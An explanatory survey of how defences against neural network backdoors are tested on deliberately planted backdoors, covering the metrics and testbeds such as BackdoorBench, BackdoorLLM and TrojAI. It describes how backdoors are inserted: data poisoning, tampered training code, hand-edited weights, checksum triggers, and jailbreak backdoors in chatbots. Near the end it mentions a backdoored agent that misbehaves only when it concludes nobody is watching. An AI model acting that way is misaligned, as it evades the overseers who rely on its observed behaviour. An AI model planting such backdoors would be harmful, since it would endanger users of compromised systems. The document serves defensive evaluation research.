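# Testing defences against neural network backdoors on planted backdoors

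## What a backdoor is and why defences are tested on planted ones

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. Some authors call a backdoor a trojan. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017 and began to publish defences a year later. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how the field evaluates these defences, analysed 183 papers. The usual evidence that a defence works is its performance on planted backdoors, which the testers put into a network themselves, so they know the trigger.

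### A stop sign with a sticker

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The label depends on the classifier's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the labels match the correct ones on a large set of examples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network on 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs to tell apart stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training pictures, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, and labelled the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. The network learned to classify ordinary signs and also to label stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

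Gu and colleagues made three such networks, each with a different sticker (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower). The networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing their sticker as speed-limit signs. On signs without a sticker, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

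The sticker is the trigger, and the speed-limit label is the target behaviour. A trigger need not be a patch on a picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as any transformation or insertion that sets off the behaviour the attacker chose, which leaves room for a phrase, a date or a style of writing. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, since otherwise the behaviour would soon show itself. For a patch on an image there is a simple formula:

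x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ holds the pixels of the sticker, and m is a mask that is 1 where the sticker goes and 0 everywhere else. The triggered image x′ is the original image with the pixels where m is 1 replaced by those of the sticker.

### Poisoning rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate

Three numbers describe a planted backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of the training examples that the attacker altered:

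poisoning rate = poisoned training examples ÷ all training examples

Abad and colleagues found that testers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that a higher rate made the backdoor work more reliably but also caused the network to make more mistakes on ordinary digits.

Clean accuracy measures the ordinary task:

clean accuracy = correctly labelled inputs without the trigger ÷ all test inputs without the trigger

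An attacker wants a backdoored network to be as accurate on ordinary pictures as a network without a backdoor, because a customer will probably check its accuracy before accepting it. This check does not reveal the backdoor, since the customer's test pictures contain no stickers. Average accuracy can also hide a larger drop in one class. In the network with the bomb sticker, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs was 76.3%, against 88.3% in the clean network, while the average over all classes fell by only about three points. A customer with no clean network for comparison would have had little reason to find these results odd.

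The attack success rate measures the backdoor itself:

attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour ÷ all triggered inputs

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) excludes from this count any input that already belongs to the target class. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 signs, of which 200 are speed-limit signs. The tester puts the sticker on the other 800, and the network classifies 744 of them as speed-limit signs, a success rate of 93%. If the tester had put stickers on all 1,000, a network without a backdoor would have scored 20% by classifying the 200 speed-limit signs correctly. Abad and colleagues define the rate without this exclusion, so anyone comparing two published rates should check whether each one excludes these inputs.

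### Three ways in

Attackers most often insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They add examples that contain the trigger, and an honest trainer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. Guo and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves such pictures on the internet for people collecting training data to pick up. The attacker may relabel the pictures, as in the stop-sign case. An attacker who cannot control the labels may instead put the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class. According to NIST, this "clean-label" version is more realistic but typically needs more poisoned examples.

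A second way to plant a backdoor is to tamper with the training code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, changed the code that computes the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Their code generated poisoned inputs while the model trained and steered the training towards high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task. The attacker in their set-up cannot modify the training data, watch the code run or get hold of the finished model.

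The attacker can also alter the weights directly. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) started from an already trained network. They looked for neurons, the network's small computing units, that they could switch off with little or no loss of accuracy. They then changed the weights so that these neurons responded strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else, and strengthened the connection from these neurons to the target label. Across four image datasets, the backdoor succeeded at least 96% of the time and reduced accuracy by about 3% or less. The method did not require the original training data.

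How an attacker inserts a backdoor determines what evidence a defence can find. A filter that inspects the stored training data may catch poisoned pictures, but it will find nothing if the attacker changed the code or the weights. Hong and colleagues argue that the defences of their day rested on an unstated assumption that backdoors are inserted by poisoning. A test that plants every backdoor by poisoning cannot show whether a defence depends on that assumption.

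### What a defence may be asked to do

Defences do four jobs, and which of them is possible depends largely on who is defending. Someone who trains a model can remove suspicious examples from the training data. Someone who buys or downloads a model usually doesn't see that data and has to judge the finished model. An operator can check each input as it arrives and reject those that seem to carry a trigger. Guo and colleagues point out that this check has to be fast, for instance in a self-driving car. The fourth job is to remove the backdoor by pruning the network (deleting some of its neurons) or by training it further. Removal succeeds if the attack success rate drops to nearly zero while clean accuracy stays about the same.

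A defence's success at one task is poor evidence that it will succeed at another. A detector may correctly flag a model without revealing anything about the trigger, and an input filter may block every stickered sign while leaving the backdoor in the network. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, notes that removal also carries a risk. Treating a clean model reduces its accuracy without any benefit, and nobody can guarantee that treating a backdoored model removes the whole backdoor.

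Reese and colleagues identify two main strategies for judging finished models. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running any input through the model. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input change that would act as a trigger.

A defence's options depend on how much access the defender has to the network. Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can read the network's weights and internal activity, and black-box if the defender can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which rules out analysing the weights.

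### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector typically returns a score, and the user picks a threshold above which a model counts as backdoored. Two rates describe the outcome:

true positive rate = backdoored models flagged ÷ all backdoored models

false positive rate = clean models flagged ÷ all clean models

The same definitions apply to single inputs or training examples as to models. Some authors, including Guo and colleagues, report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.

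Take four models. A and B have backdoors, and a detector gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.4. C and D are clean, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1. The two rates depend on where the user puts the threshold:

| Threshold | Models flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | A, C | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | A, B, C | 100% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, the ROC-AUC, summarises the detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores above a randomly chosen clean one, with a tie counting as half. The example has four such pairs. A scores above both C and D, and B scores above D but below C, so the ROC-AUC is three out of four, or 0.75. Random guessing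 gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1.

Even a perfect ROC-AUC does not determine which threshold to use. A company with one downloaded model has nothing to rank it against and must decide whether a score such as 0.6 is too high. A threshold that worked well on one collection of models may be wrong for another.

### Why the tester has to plant the backdoor

A tester can calculate all these rates only if the right answers are known. The true positive rate requires knowing which models have backdoors, the false positive rate requires knowing which do not, and the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger. If a detector is run on a model of unknown history from a public repository, the tester cannot tell whether a flag is a discovery or a false alarm, or whether a pass is correct or a miss.

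Inspecting a model more closely does not always reveal whether it has a backdoor. Reese and colleagues note that when a network consistently mislabels one kind of input, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is a backdoor or bad training. NIST cites a theoretical result that backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data, unless one makes some assumption about the attack. The training algorithm treats a sticker that goes with the speed-limit label much like stripes that go with the label "zebra". The sticker is a backdoor because somebody put it there on purpose, and a tester can be sure of that only by having planted it.

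Real backdoored models could in principle serve as test cases with known answers, but hardly any are available. Reese and colleagues report that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild, and that TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems when tried on models from repositories. This is limited reassurance, because the hit rates of those methods are themselves known only from planted backdoors. To obtain cases with known answers, TrojAI's test teams produced 19,264 trained models, roughly half of them with backdoors.

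### The parts of a testbed

A testbed is the whole set-up for such a test. It starts with a planting procedure, which specifies the trigger, the target behaviour, the route of attack and, for attacks that use poisoned data, the poisoning rate. The procedure should also include a check that the backdoor works, because missing a backdoor that has no effect is not a failure of the defence.

The testbed also needs clean counterparts, models made in the same way but without the backdoor. Testers need them to count false alarms and to measure how much of an effect is due to the backdoor. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues put a yellow square on signs and tested both a clean and a backdoored network on them. The clean network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because any sticker makes a sign harder to read, while the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 1.3%. Abad and colleagues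 found that most papers do not discuss how the proposed defence affects a clean model.

The rules of access specify whether the defender may read the weights, how many clean examples they get, and whether they may practise on other models with known backdoors. These rules can decide the result, because many defences need auxiliary models, which somebody has to train first, and others need samples of poisoned data, which a real defender would seldom have. The last part is the scorer, which compares the defence's answers with the known truth. For a removal method, it measures clean accuracy and attack success rate before and after treatment.

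### The tester chooses the backdoors

Planting backdoors lets testers count a defence's errors, but the testers also decide which backdoors exist, and a defence can do well by matching those decisions. Gu and colleagues put the triggers for their digit classifiers in the bottom right corner of the image. Four years later, Hong and colleagues used a different method of attack but put their square patches in the same corner in three of their four datasets. A detector that searched only that corner could do very well on all of these models but would miss a trigger in the top left.

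Milder forms of this problem are common. NIST observes that most defences were designed for convolutional image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. In the survey by Abad and colleagues, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and none of the five most popular attacks was newer than 2021. Anyone who published a defence in 2025 and tested it on those five attacks had had about four years to study them.

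## Choosing a testbed for the question at hand

Testers can choose from several existing testbeds, and a defence can do well on one and badly on another. Before picking one, a tester has to settle who the attacker is, what the defender can see, what the defence will be used to judge, and which result would change a decision.

### The decisions that come before the tool

A test should include the backdoors that the expected attacker could plant. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 20 attacks by what the attacker controls. Twelve need access only to the training data, seven need control of the training process, and one is listed under both. An attacker who controls training can adjust the trigger and the weights together. None of the 20 directly edits the weights of a finished network, the method Hong and colleagues used, so a tester concerned about that method has to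 add it.

The defender's access rules out many defences. Many removal methods need a small set of clean examples, while a few, such as the pruning method CLP, need only the model. The tester should give a defence only what its real user would have. Wu and colleagues gave several methods clean examples amounting to 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures. Those results are a poor guide to how well the methods would work for someone who buys a model and has only thirty clean pictures.

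A testbed can provide fewer test cases for a defence that judges models than for one that judges single inputs. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained ten backdoored models and made 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs per model. For each attack and setting, this gives an input filter up to 1,000 triggered inputs to judge, but a model detector only ten backdoored models.

The number of models a test needs depends on the decision it will inform. Suppose a company will adopt a detector only if it flags fewer than 5% of clean models. A detector with a true false positive rate of 5% would flag none of n clean models with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The company therefore needs to test at least 59 clean models, with no false alarms, to be reasonably confident that the detector meets its requirement. A testbed with 20 clean models is too small,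 even if the detector flags none of them.

### Many attacks against many defences

TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench are open collections of code for planting backdoors in image classifiers and running defences against them. By February 2022, TrojanZoo included 8 attacks and 14 defences. Its users can change the trigger, the network and the attack, and write their own attacks. Small changes can matter a great deal. When Pang and colleagues replaced a three-by-three square trigger with nine pixels scattered at random, the success rate of the sticker attack from *BadNets* rose from 72.4% to 97.6%.

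The platform is most useful for showing that a defence's rating depends on the attack. One defence, STRIP, is an input filter that blends each incoming picture with clean ones. If the label hardly changes, STRIP flags the picture as triggered, because a trigger tends to dominate the blend. At a 5% false positive rate, STRIP caught 7% of the triggered inputs for the *BadNets* attack and 99% for IMC, an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together.

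Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, was less effective against IMC. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign that label to pictures from all other classes. It flags the label if that change is abnormally small, as measured by an index on which values above 2 count as suspicious. The index averaged 3.08 for the *BadNets* models and 1.66 for the IMC models, so Neural Cleanse tended to miss IMC, which the input filter caught almost every time. Testing with only one of these backdoors would have given a wrong idea of at least one defence.

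BackdoorBench is larger. Its 2024 version has 20 attacks, 32 defences and 18 analysis tools, and Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. The pairings cover four datasets, four network designs and five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. The main comparison uses only 12 of the attacks and 16 of the defences.

Wu and colleagues summarise many of these pairings with a defence effectiveness rate, which rewards a fall in attack success and penalises a fall in clean accuracy:

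defence effectiveness rate = [max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) ÷ 2, or 0.935. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so a published score of 0.6 is only 0.1 better than no defence.

By this measure, most defences easily handled the *BadNets* attack. They did much worse against Blended, an old attack that lays a faint pattern over the whole image. A new defence that has beaten only *BadNets* has therefore passed an easy test. Most defences also scored clearly lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three simpler datasets. The networks are also weaker there, with the standard one reaching 57.8% accuracy without any backdoor, compared with 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

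### How much the settings matter

Wu and colleagues found that how a higher poisoning rate affects a backdoor defence depends on the method. Methods that filter out poisoned examples mostly did worse as the rate rose, presumably because more of those examples slipped through. With methods that fine-tune the model on clean data, attack success after the defence first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply.

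The clearest case of a result that depends on the poisoning rate is ABL, a defence applied during training. It sets aside examples whose loss is unusually low early on, because networks tend to learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, and later trains the model to forget them. Wu and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 against an attack that leaves the labels unchanged. At a poisoning rate of 5%, all 500 examples that ABL set aside were clean, so the backdoor survived. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. A paper that tested ABL at only one of these rates could have judged it useless or excellent, depending on the rate.

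The defence's own settings have a similar effect. How aggressively pruning methods pruned strongly affected both clean accuracy and remaining attack success, while the setting that Wu and colleagues varied for ABL had little effect. A tester can therefore easily make a pruning method look better than it is by choosing its setting after seeing the attack success rate, which a real defender cannot measure. The tester should choose the settings on one group of backdoored models and report results on another.

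Some defences also depend on the network's design. Three of the pruning methods in the comparison rely on batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Many newer designs don't have these layers.

Chance also affects how well a planted backdoor works. Testers usually pick the examples to poison at random, and Wu and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same attack can have quite different success rates. When they compared ways of choosing the examples, the choice mattered at a poisoning rate of 1% but made little difference at 10%. Training only one model per setting therefore gives weak evidence, especially at low poisoning rates.

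Finally, they moved the trigger after training. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor planted with a patch in the top left corner could also respond to a patch in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. On CIFAR-100, which has similar pictures but ten times as many classes, this pattern did not appear. A tester who wants to know how closely an input must match the trigger has to measure this for each dataset.

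### Text, sound and chatbots

Results on images do not reliably carry over to other types of data. Reese and colleagues found that detection techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that the teams in TrojAI had to do a lot of new work for each new domain. *BackdoorMBTI* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) is a testbed for this problem. It has 11 datasets, 17 attacks (eight on images, five on text and four on audio) and seven defences that the researchers expected to work on any type of data. Each model handles only one type, so the testbed does not cover systems that read a picture and a caption together.

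BackdoorMBTI can also add noise to the data and errors to the labels. Yu and colleagues report that this had little effect on the attacks but improved the defences' performance. If that holds more widely, tests on data without these flaws may underrate some defences.

A language model that writes free text has many more possible outputs than a classifier, and its backdoors can take more forms. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assembled eight attacks and seven defences and reported over 200 experiments on six language models, the newest from 2024. Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data, one edits the weights, one manipulates the model's internal signals, and one hides a false reasoning step in worked examples placed in the prompt. This last attack leaves the model unchanged, so inspecting the weights will not reveal it.

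Six of the defences were tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chatbot from Meta, with two kinds of backdoor. When the trigger is present, a refusal backdoor makes the model turn down ordinary requests, and a jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests it is supposed to refuse. CleanGen, which acts while the model is generating text, reduced the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from 84.1% to 0.1%. The jailbreak backdoors still had an average success rate of 42.2% against CleanGen, and between 83% and 86% against the other five defences.

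These jailbreak results should be compared with an average of 84.2% without any defence, the figure from Li and colleagues' main jailbreaking results. Against that baseline, five of the six defences had practically no effect. Li and colleagues also give an undefended average of 96.1%, which would mean that every defence helped somewhat, but the five values behind it are identical to those they report elsewhere for a different backdoor, one that makes the model misjudge the sentiment of a text.

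CleanGen removed about four fifths of the trigger's added effect. With CleanGen, the backdoored models still complied with 42.2% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but they complied with about a third even without the trigger, so a perfect defence against it would have left roughly that much. Li and colleagues tested the defences only on backdoors planted by poisoning, because they found no public code for defences against the other types.

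### TrojAI, from 2019 to 2026

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community, presented its TrojAI program to possible participants in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Research teams built detectors for buyers who have only the finished model, and NIST ran the detectors on models the teams had never seen.

The work proceeded in rounds, each with its own task and set of models. The first, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Rounds on text followed in 2021, although Yu and colleagues leave TrojAI out of their list of benchmarks that cover both images and text. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to the removal of backdoors. Later rounds included object detection, agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), and classifiers that detect suspicious network traffic or malware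 in files. Modern language models were added only in 2024, after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models. Reese and colleagues published the final report in January 2026.

TrojAI's 19,264 models range from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They include 6,790 image classifiers and 6,882 smaller text models, but only 194 large language models. Those 194 make up 1% of the models and take up a quarter of the storage. The number of models per round shrank as the models grew, as these six rounds show (the average sizes come from dividing each round's total storage by its number of models):

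| Round | Models | Average size |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of texts, March 2021 | 2,664 | 13 MB |
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,200 | 103 MB |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 486 | 295 MB |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 360 | 572 MB |
| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 147 | 2.2 GB |
| Pre-trained language models, April 2024 | 24 | 12.7 GB |

Rounds with small models did not always have many of them, though one on malware in PDF files had 360 models totalling 61 MB. No round with models of several gigabytes each had more than a few dozen.

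Rounds with fewer models give weaker evidence. The March 2021 round had 504 test models, so if half were clean, one false alarm changed the false positive rate by 0.4 percentage points. The April 2024 round had 12, and on the same assumption one false alarm changed the rate by 17 points. Developers also had only 12 models to practise on in that round, compared with 1,656 in March 2021. A claim that a detector works on large language models therefore rests on much less evidence than one would expect from the programme's total.

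TrojAI is the best of these testbeds for testing whether a detector works on unfamiliar models without its developers' help. It is less suited to explaining why a detector fails. Pang and colleagues point out that the contest hides which attack produced which model, and that its attacks are fixed, so researchers cannot use it to try an attack designed against a particular defence.

### Matching the question to the testbed

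| Question | Where to start | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new image defence beat older ones across many attacks? | BackdoorBench | Small pictures |
| Which changes to the trigger or the attack defeat it? | TrojanZoo | No attacks newer than early 2022 |
| Can a detector pick out backdoored models it has never seen? | TrojAI | Fixed attacks, few large models |
| Does one method work on images, text and audio? | BackdoorMBTI | One type of data per model |
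| Can a defence stop a trigger in a chatbot? | BackdoorLLM | Older models, defences tried only on poisoned data |

Someone who only wants to watch a backdoor form in a handful of neurons can use NIST's neural network calculator, a simulator that runs in a web browser.

A tester has to build a new testbed when the existing collections lack the kind of model, trigger or harm in question. They may lack language-model agents, for example, which use tools and act over many steps. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoored agent that first works out whether a person is watching and misbehaves only if nobody is. Its trigger is a conclusion the agent draws from its situation, and a testbed of fixed patches and phrases has no triggers of that kind.

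Often a tester only needs to extend an existing testbed, by applying the attack code from BackdoorBench or TrojanZoo to another network or dataset. Producing the models can still take a lot of compute. TrojAI's test teams made 28,235 models beyond those used in the rounds, some of which missed the accuracy requirement while others were surplus.

### A buyer with a downloaded classifier

Suppose a company that makes delivery robots downloads a traffic-sign classifier from a public repository. It can read the weights and has a few hundred labelled photographs of signs, but not the model's training data. The possible attacker is the model's publisher, who could have tampered with the data, the training, the weights or the structure of the network. The company has to decide whether to use the model as it is, try to remove any backdoor first, or look for another model.

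Without the training data, the company cannot use data filters or ABL. Weight analysis is fast, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models and when the defender has a reference set of similar models. If TrojAI's public image collections include the same network design as the company's model, the company can train a weight-based detector on them.

Trigger inversion needs no reference set to produce a score. In tests by Pang and colleagues, Neural Cleanse's average index was above 2 for six of the eight attacks. It was below 2 for IMC and for ESB, an attack that adds a small trigger-recognising module to the network. ABS, a method that looks for neurons with an abnormally strong effect on one label, averaged above 2 for all seven attacks on which it could run. Each method took about half an hour per model, so the company has time to run both. It should also compare the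 network's structure with the published design, which could reveal an extra module that neither method is designed to find.

The company still doesn't know how often these methods would flag a clean traffic-sign classifier, because Pang and colleagues' table of the index covers only backdoored models. Both TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench support GTSRB, a public collection of about 52,000 pictures of German traffic signs. The company could train 59 or more clean classifiers of the same design on these pictures, use the existing attack code to backdoor a similar number, and run its detectors on all of them.

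A company that can train 59 good classifiers could use one of them instead of the downloaded model. This plan therefore makes sense only if the downloaded model is better than any the company can train, perhaps because its publisher had private data. In that case the counterparts also differ from the downloaded model in their training data, and this difference could itself raise or lower a detector's score.

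If a detector flags the model and a comparable one is available, the company should probably take the other one, because it loses little if the alarm is false. If no detector flags the model, the company can still try to remove any backdoor as a precaution. In tests by Pang and colleagues, fine-pruning, which removes rarely used neurons and then trains the network a little further, changed clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It lowered the success rate of the *BadNets* attack by 83 points but that of IMC by only 27. Adversarial retraining, which trains the network to resist deliberately misleading inputs, lowered the success rate of every attack by at least 83 points, but clean accuracy fell by 10 to 11 points. For a robot that reads traffic signs, that loss could cause more accidents than the backdoor would.

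## Proximity analysis in a small simulator

A traffic-sign classifier can have millions of weights and take hours to train, so when a defence fails on one, the tester often can't see why. NIST's neural network calculator lets users train a tiny network in seconds, plant a backdoor in it and inspect all of its internal workings. NIST researchers have used it to study two defences. One checks a whole network by measuring how evenly it uses its internal states. The other, proximity analysis, checks each prediction by comparing it with the labels of nearby training points.

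### Dots in two colours

*Scientific Calculator for Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski, 2020) extends TensorFlow Playground, a web page that shows small networks as they train. Each input is a dot on a square of 12 by 12 units, and the network classifies it as blue or orange from its position. The dots form one of four patterns: a blue disc inside an orange ring, four blocks coloured like a chessboard, two clouds, or two intertwined spirals. The user can store a trained network or a set of dots, recall it, and add or subtract another, as with the memory keys on a calculator.

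In 2020, screen size limited the network to six hidden layers (the layers between input and output) of eight neurons each. The 2024 version has room for eight hidden layers of eight neurons. The network can receive up to ten numbers about each dot, such as its two coordinates, their squares and their product.

The user can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with a patch of wrongly coloured dots, such as an orange circle in the middle of the blue disc. A network trained on these dots learns to classify that circle as orange. The patch is only loosely like the sticker on a stop sign. A sticker can be put on any stop sign, which remains recognisable as a stop sign. A dot has no features except its position, so it can acquire the trigger only by moving into the patch.

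### Counting the states of a layer

The state of a layer is a string that records which of its neurons have a positive output when a dot passes through the network, with 1 for each neuron that does and 0 for each that doesn't. A layer of eight neurons has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, such as 01101000.

Bajcsy, Schaub and Majurski (2021), in *Designing Trojan Detectors in Neural Networks Using Interactive Simulations*, counted how often each state occurred among the dots of each colour. They compared these counts with an ideal layer, in which the colours share the states equally and each colour uses all its states equally often. Their measure is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to express how far one set of probabilities is from another:

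D = Σ qᵢ · log₂(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of, say, the blue dots that produce state i, and pᵢ is the share in the ideal layer. With m colours and n possible states, each colour has n/m states, so pᵢ = m/n for the states that belong to it. Working out which states belong to which colour takes a lot of computing. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore used m/n for every state that occurred, which gives a simpler formula:

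D̂ = Σ qᵢ · log₂ qᵢ − log₂(m/n)

They call this value the inefficiency of the layer for that colour. With eight neurons and two colours, the last term adds 7, and the inefficiency falls as the dots spread over more states:

| States that the blue dots produce | Inefficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 4, equally often | 5 |
| 128, equally often | 0 |
| 256, equally often | −1 |

A negative value means the blue dots take up more than their share of the states. Bajcsy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layer is too small for its task.

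Their hypothesis is that a backdoored network has more to encode than a clean one, so it should use more states and be less inefficient. To test it, they trained a clean counterpart for each backdoored network and subtracted one inefficiency from the other:

Δ(blue) = D̂(clean network, blue) − D̂(backdoored network, blue)

They calculated Δ(orange) in the same way, and calculated both values for every layer, using only dots without the trigger. If Δ is clearly positive for blue and clearly negative for orange, they conclude that the trigger lies among the blue dots and turns them orange. If both values are clearly positive, they conclude that there are triggers among the dots of both colours.

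### Results for the nine triggers

The calculator offers nine kinds of planted patch. The networks in the main comparisons had six layers of eight neurons, and training was meant to continue until accuracy was close to 100%. Bajcsy and colleagues obtained mixed results:

| Planted patch | Pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small orange circle | Disc | Correct: blue to orange |
| Larger orange circle | Disc | Correct: blue to orange |
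| Orange square | Chessboard | Expected signs after the first layer, but training depended on the starting weights |
| The same square, shifted | Chessboard | Training never came close to 100% accuracy |
| Blue square | Chessboard | Expected signs after the first layer, but training depended on the starting weights |
| Two orange squares | Chessboard | Triggers in both colours |
| One circle in each colour | Clouds | Correct: triggers in both colours |
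| Four orange stretches | Spirals | Correct: blue to orange |
| Four stretches in each colour | Spirals | Differences close to zero |

The result for the two orange squares is doubtful. Bajcsy and colleagues describe this backdoor as having triggers in both colours, which would make the result correct, but their table of patches lists only orange squares. For the last patch, Δ was as low as −0.034 for blue and 0.035 for orange. From these values they suggest that the triggers are probably in both colours, but their scheme also marks values in this region as not detectable.

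Chance is a problem even for the clearest results. Retraining the same network from different starting weights changed its inefficiency, with a standard deviation of about 0.46 on average and 0.36 for the disc pattern. If two networks are trained independently, the standard deviation of the difference between them is √2 times larger, or about 0.51 for the disc. The smallest Δ(blue) for the two circles in the disc was just over 0.454, and two clean networks could easily differ by that much in a single layer.

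Some of the evidence is harder to explain by chance. For both circles, Δ(blue) was positive and Δ(orange) was negative in every layer. The larger circle has 2.25 times the area of the smaller one, and its differences were on average 2.37 times as large for blue and 2.24 times as large for orange. These results suggest that the measure responds to the backdoor, but two sizes are too few to establish a rule, and the layers of one network are not independent.

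Bajcsy and colleagues report neither a true positive rate nor a false positive rate for this detector. The calculator is fast enough for a user to estimate the false positive rate by training 40 clean networks, pairing them off, and counting how many of the 20 pairs the method flags.

A detector of this kind also needs a clean counterpart with the same design and about the same accuracy, which someone who has downloaded a single model doesn't have. Bajcsy and colleagues found that they could not use these values to compare networks with different numbers of layers. Reese and colleagues include the experiments in TrojAI's final report, which leaves open how to design a real detector. Such a detector might compare models pair by pair, or group many models by their values and look for the clean group. The report then applies the idea to TrojAI's image classifiers, recording how much of each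 part of a network is used for pictures of one class.

The measure may also stop working in wide layers. The term log₂(m/n) cancels in Δ, so only the spread of the dots over the states matters. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible states. If each of 1,000 blue training inputs produced its own state in both networks, the spread would be the same in both, and Δ would be zero with or without a backdoor. When a reviewer asked how the results would change with more classes, Bajcsy and colleagues said they did not know yet and the simulator could handle only two. They also said they could not offer general guidelines for designing detectors.

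### A backdoor with a secret key

*Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) uses the simulator to study a backdoor in the program that runs the network. The backdoor relies on a checksum, a short number computed from the digits of a longer one, such as the check digit in a bank account number. The attacker picks a secret key and adds a few lines of code that compare it with the checksum of a number inside the program. If they match, the code reverses the sign of an output. The simulator can put this code at the network's output or inside its neurons. The network's output is positive for blue and negative for orange, so reversing its sign changes the colour. Reversing the sign of a neuron's output usually changes the final colour too.

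A tiny change to the input can produce a match. In Bajcsy and Bros's example, the dot moved sideways by less than 0.00000002 units, and the output went from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly −1. The weights are those of a clean network, so analysing them cannot reveal the backdoor. When Bajcsy and Bros trained a network with the altered code and put its weights into a clean program, the backdoor no longer worked.

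The idea comes from theoretical work on digital signatures, which includes proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected. The simulated version is much weaker, because its checksum has only 256 possible values and ordinary points match the key by accident. With the key set to 113, the labels of 13 test points flipped although nobody had moved them. If there were as many test points as training points (250), that would be about 5% of them, and an ordinary accuracy check would probably reveal a problem. A real attacker would need a much longer checksum. The accidental matches are useful for testing a defence, though, because they provide flipped points whose correct labels the tester knows.

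### How the neighbours vote

A triggered dot lies almost exactly where the original dot was. If most of the training points around it are blue, it should probably be blue too, whatever the network's output. Proximity analysis turns this into a procedure with four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every two blue training points, between every two orange ones, and between every blue point and every orange one.
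2. Sort the distances into bins of equal width ΔR. This gives three histograms: hP for the blue pairs, hN for the orange pairs and hNP for the mixed pairs.
3. Find the bin in which pairs of the same colour are most common relative to mixed pairs, and use the middle of that bin as the radius R.
4. Count the blue and orange training points within R of each test point. If the colour opposite to the network's label dominates, change the label.

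The formula for the third step is:

R = ΔR × (0.5 + argmaxₖ [hPₖ · hNₖ ÷ hNPₖ])

The term argmaxₖ stands for the number of the bin in which the ratio is largest, counting from zero.

Bajcsy and Bros's example had 6,328 orange pairs, 9,316 blue pairs and 15,481 mixed pairs. A set of n points forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there must have been 113 orange and 137 blue points, which matches the mixed count because 113 × 137 = 15,481. The first bin had the largest ratio, and its midpoint gave R = √2/2, or about 0.707.

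That radius depends as much on the choice of bins as on the data. The smallest radius the formula can return is the middle of the first bin, which is 0.707 here because the bins were √2 wide. With bins half as wide and the first bin still ahead, R would have been about 0.35. The number of voters is also small. If 250 points were spread evenly over the square, a circle of radius 0.707 would contain fewer than three of them on average. The actual patterns leave parts of the square empty, so the circles around most dots contain somewhat more.

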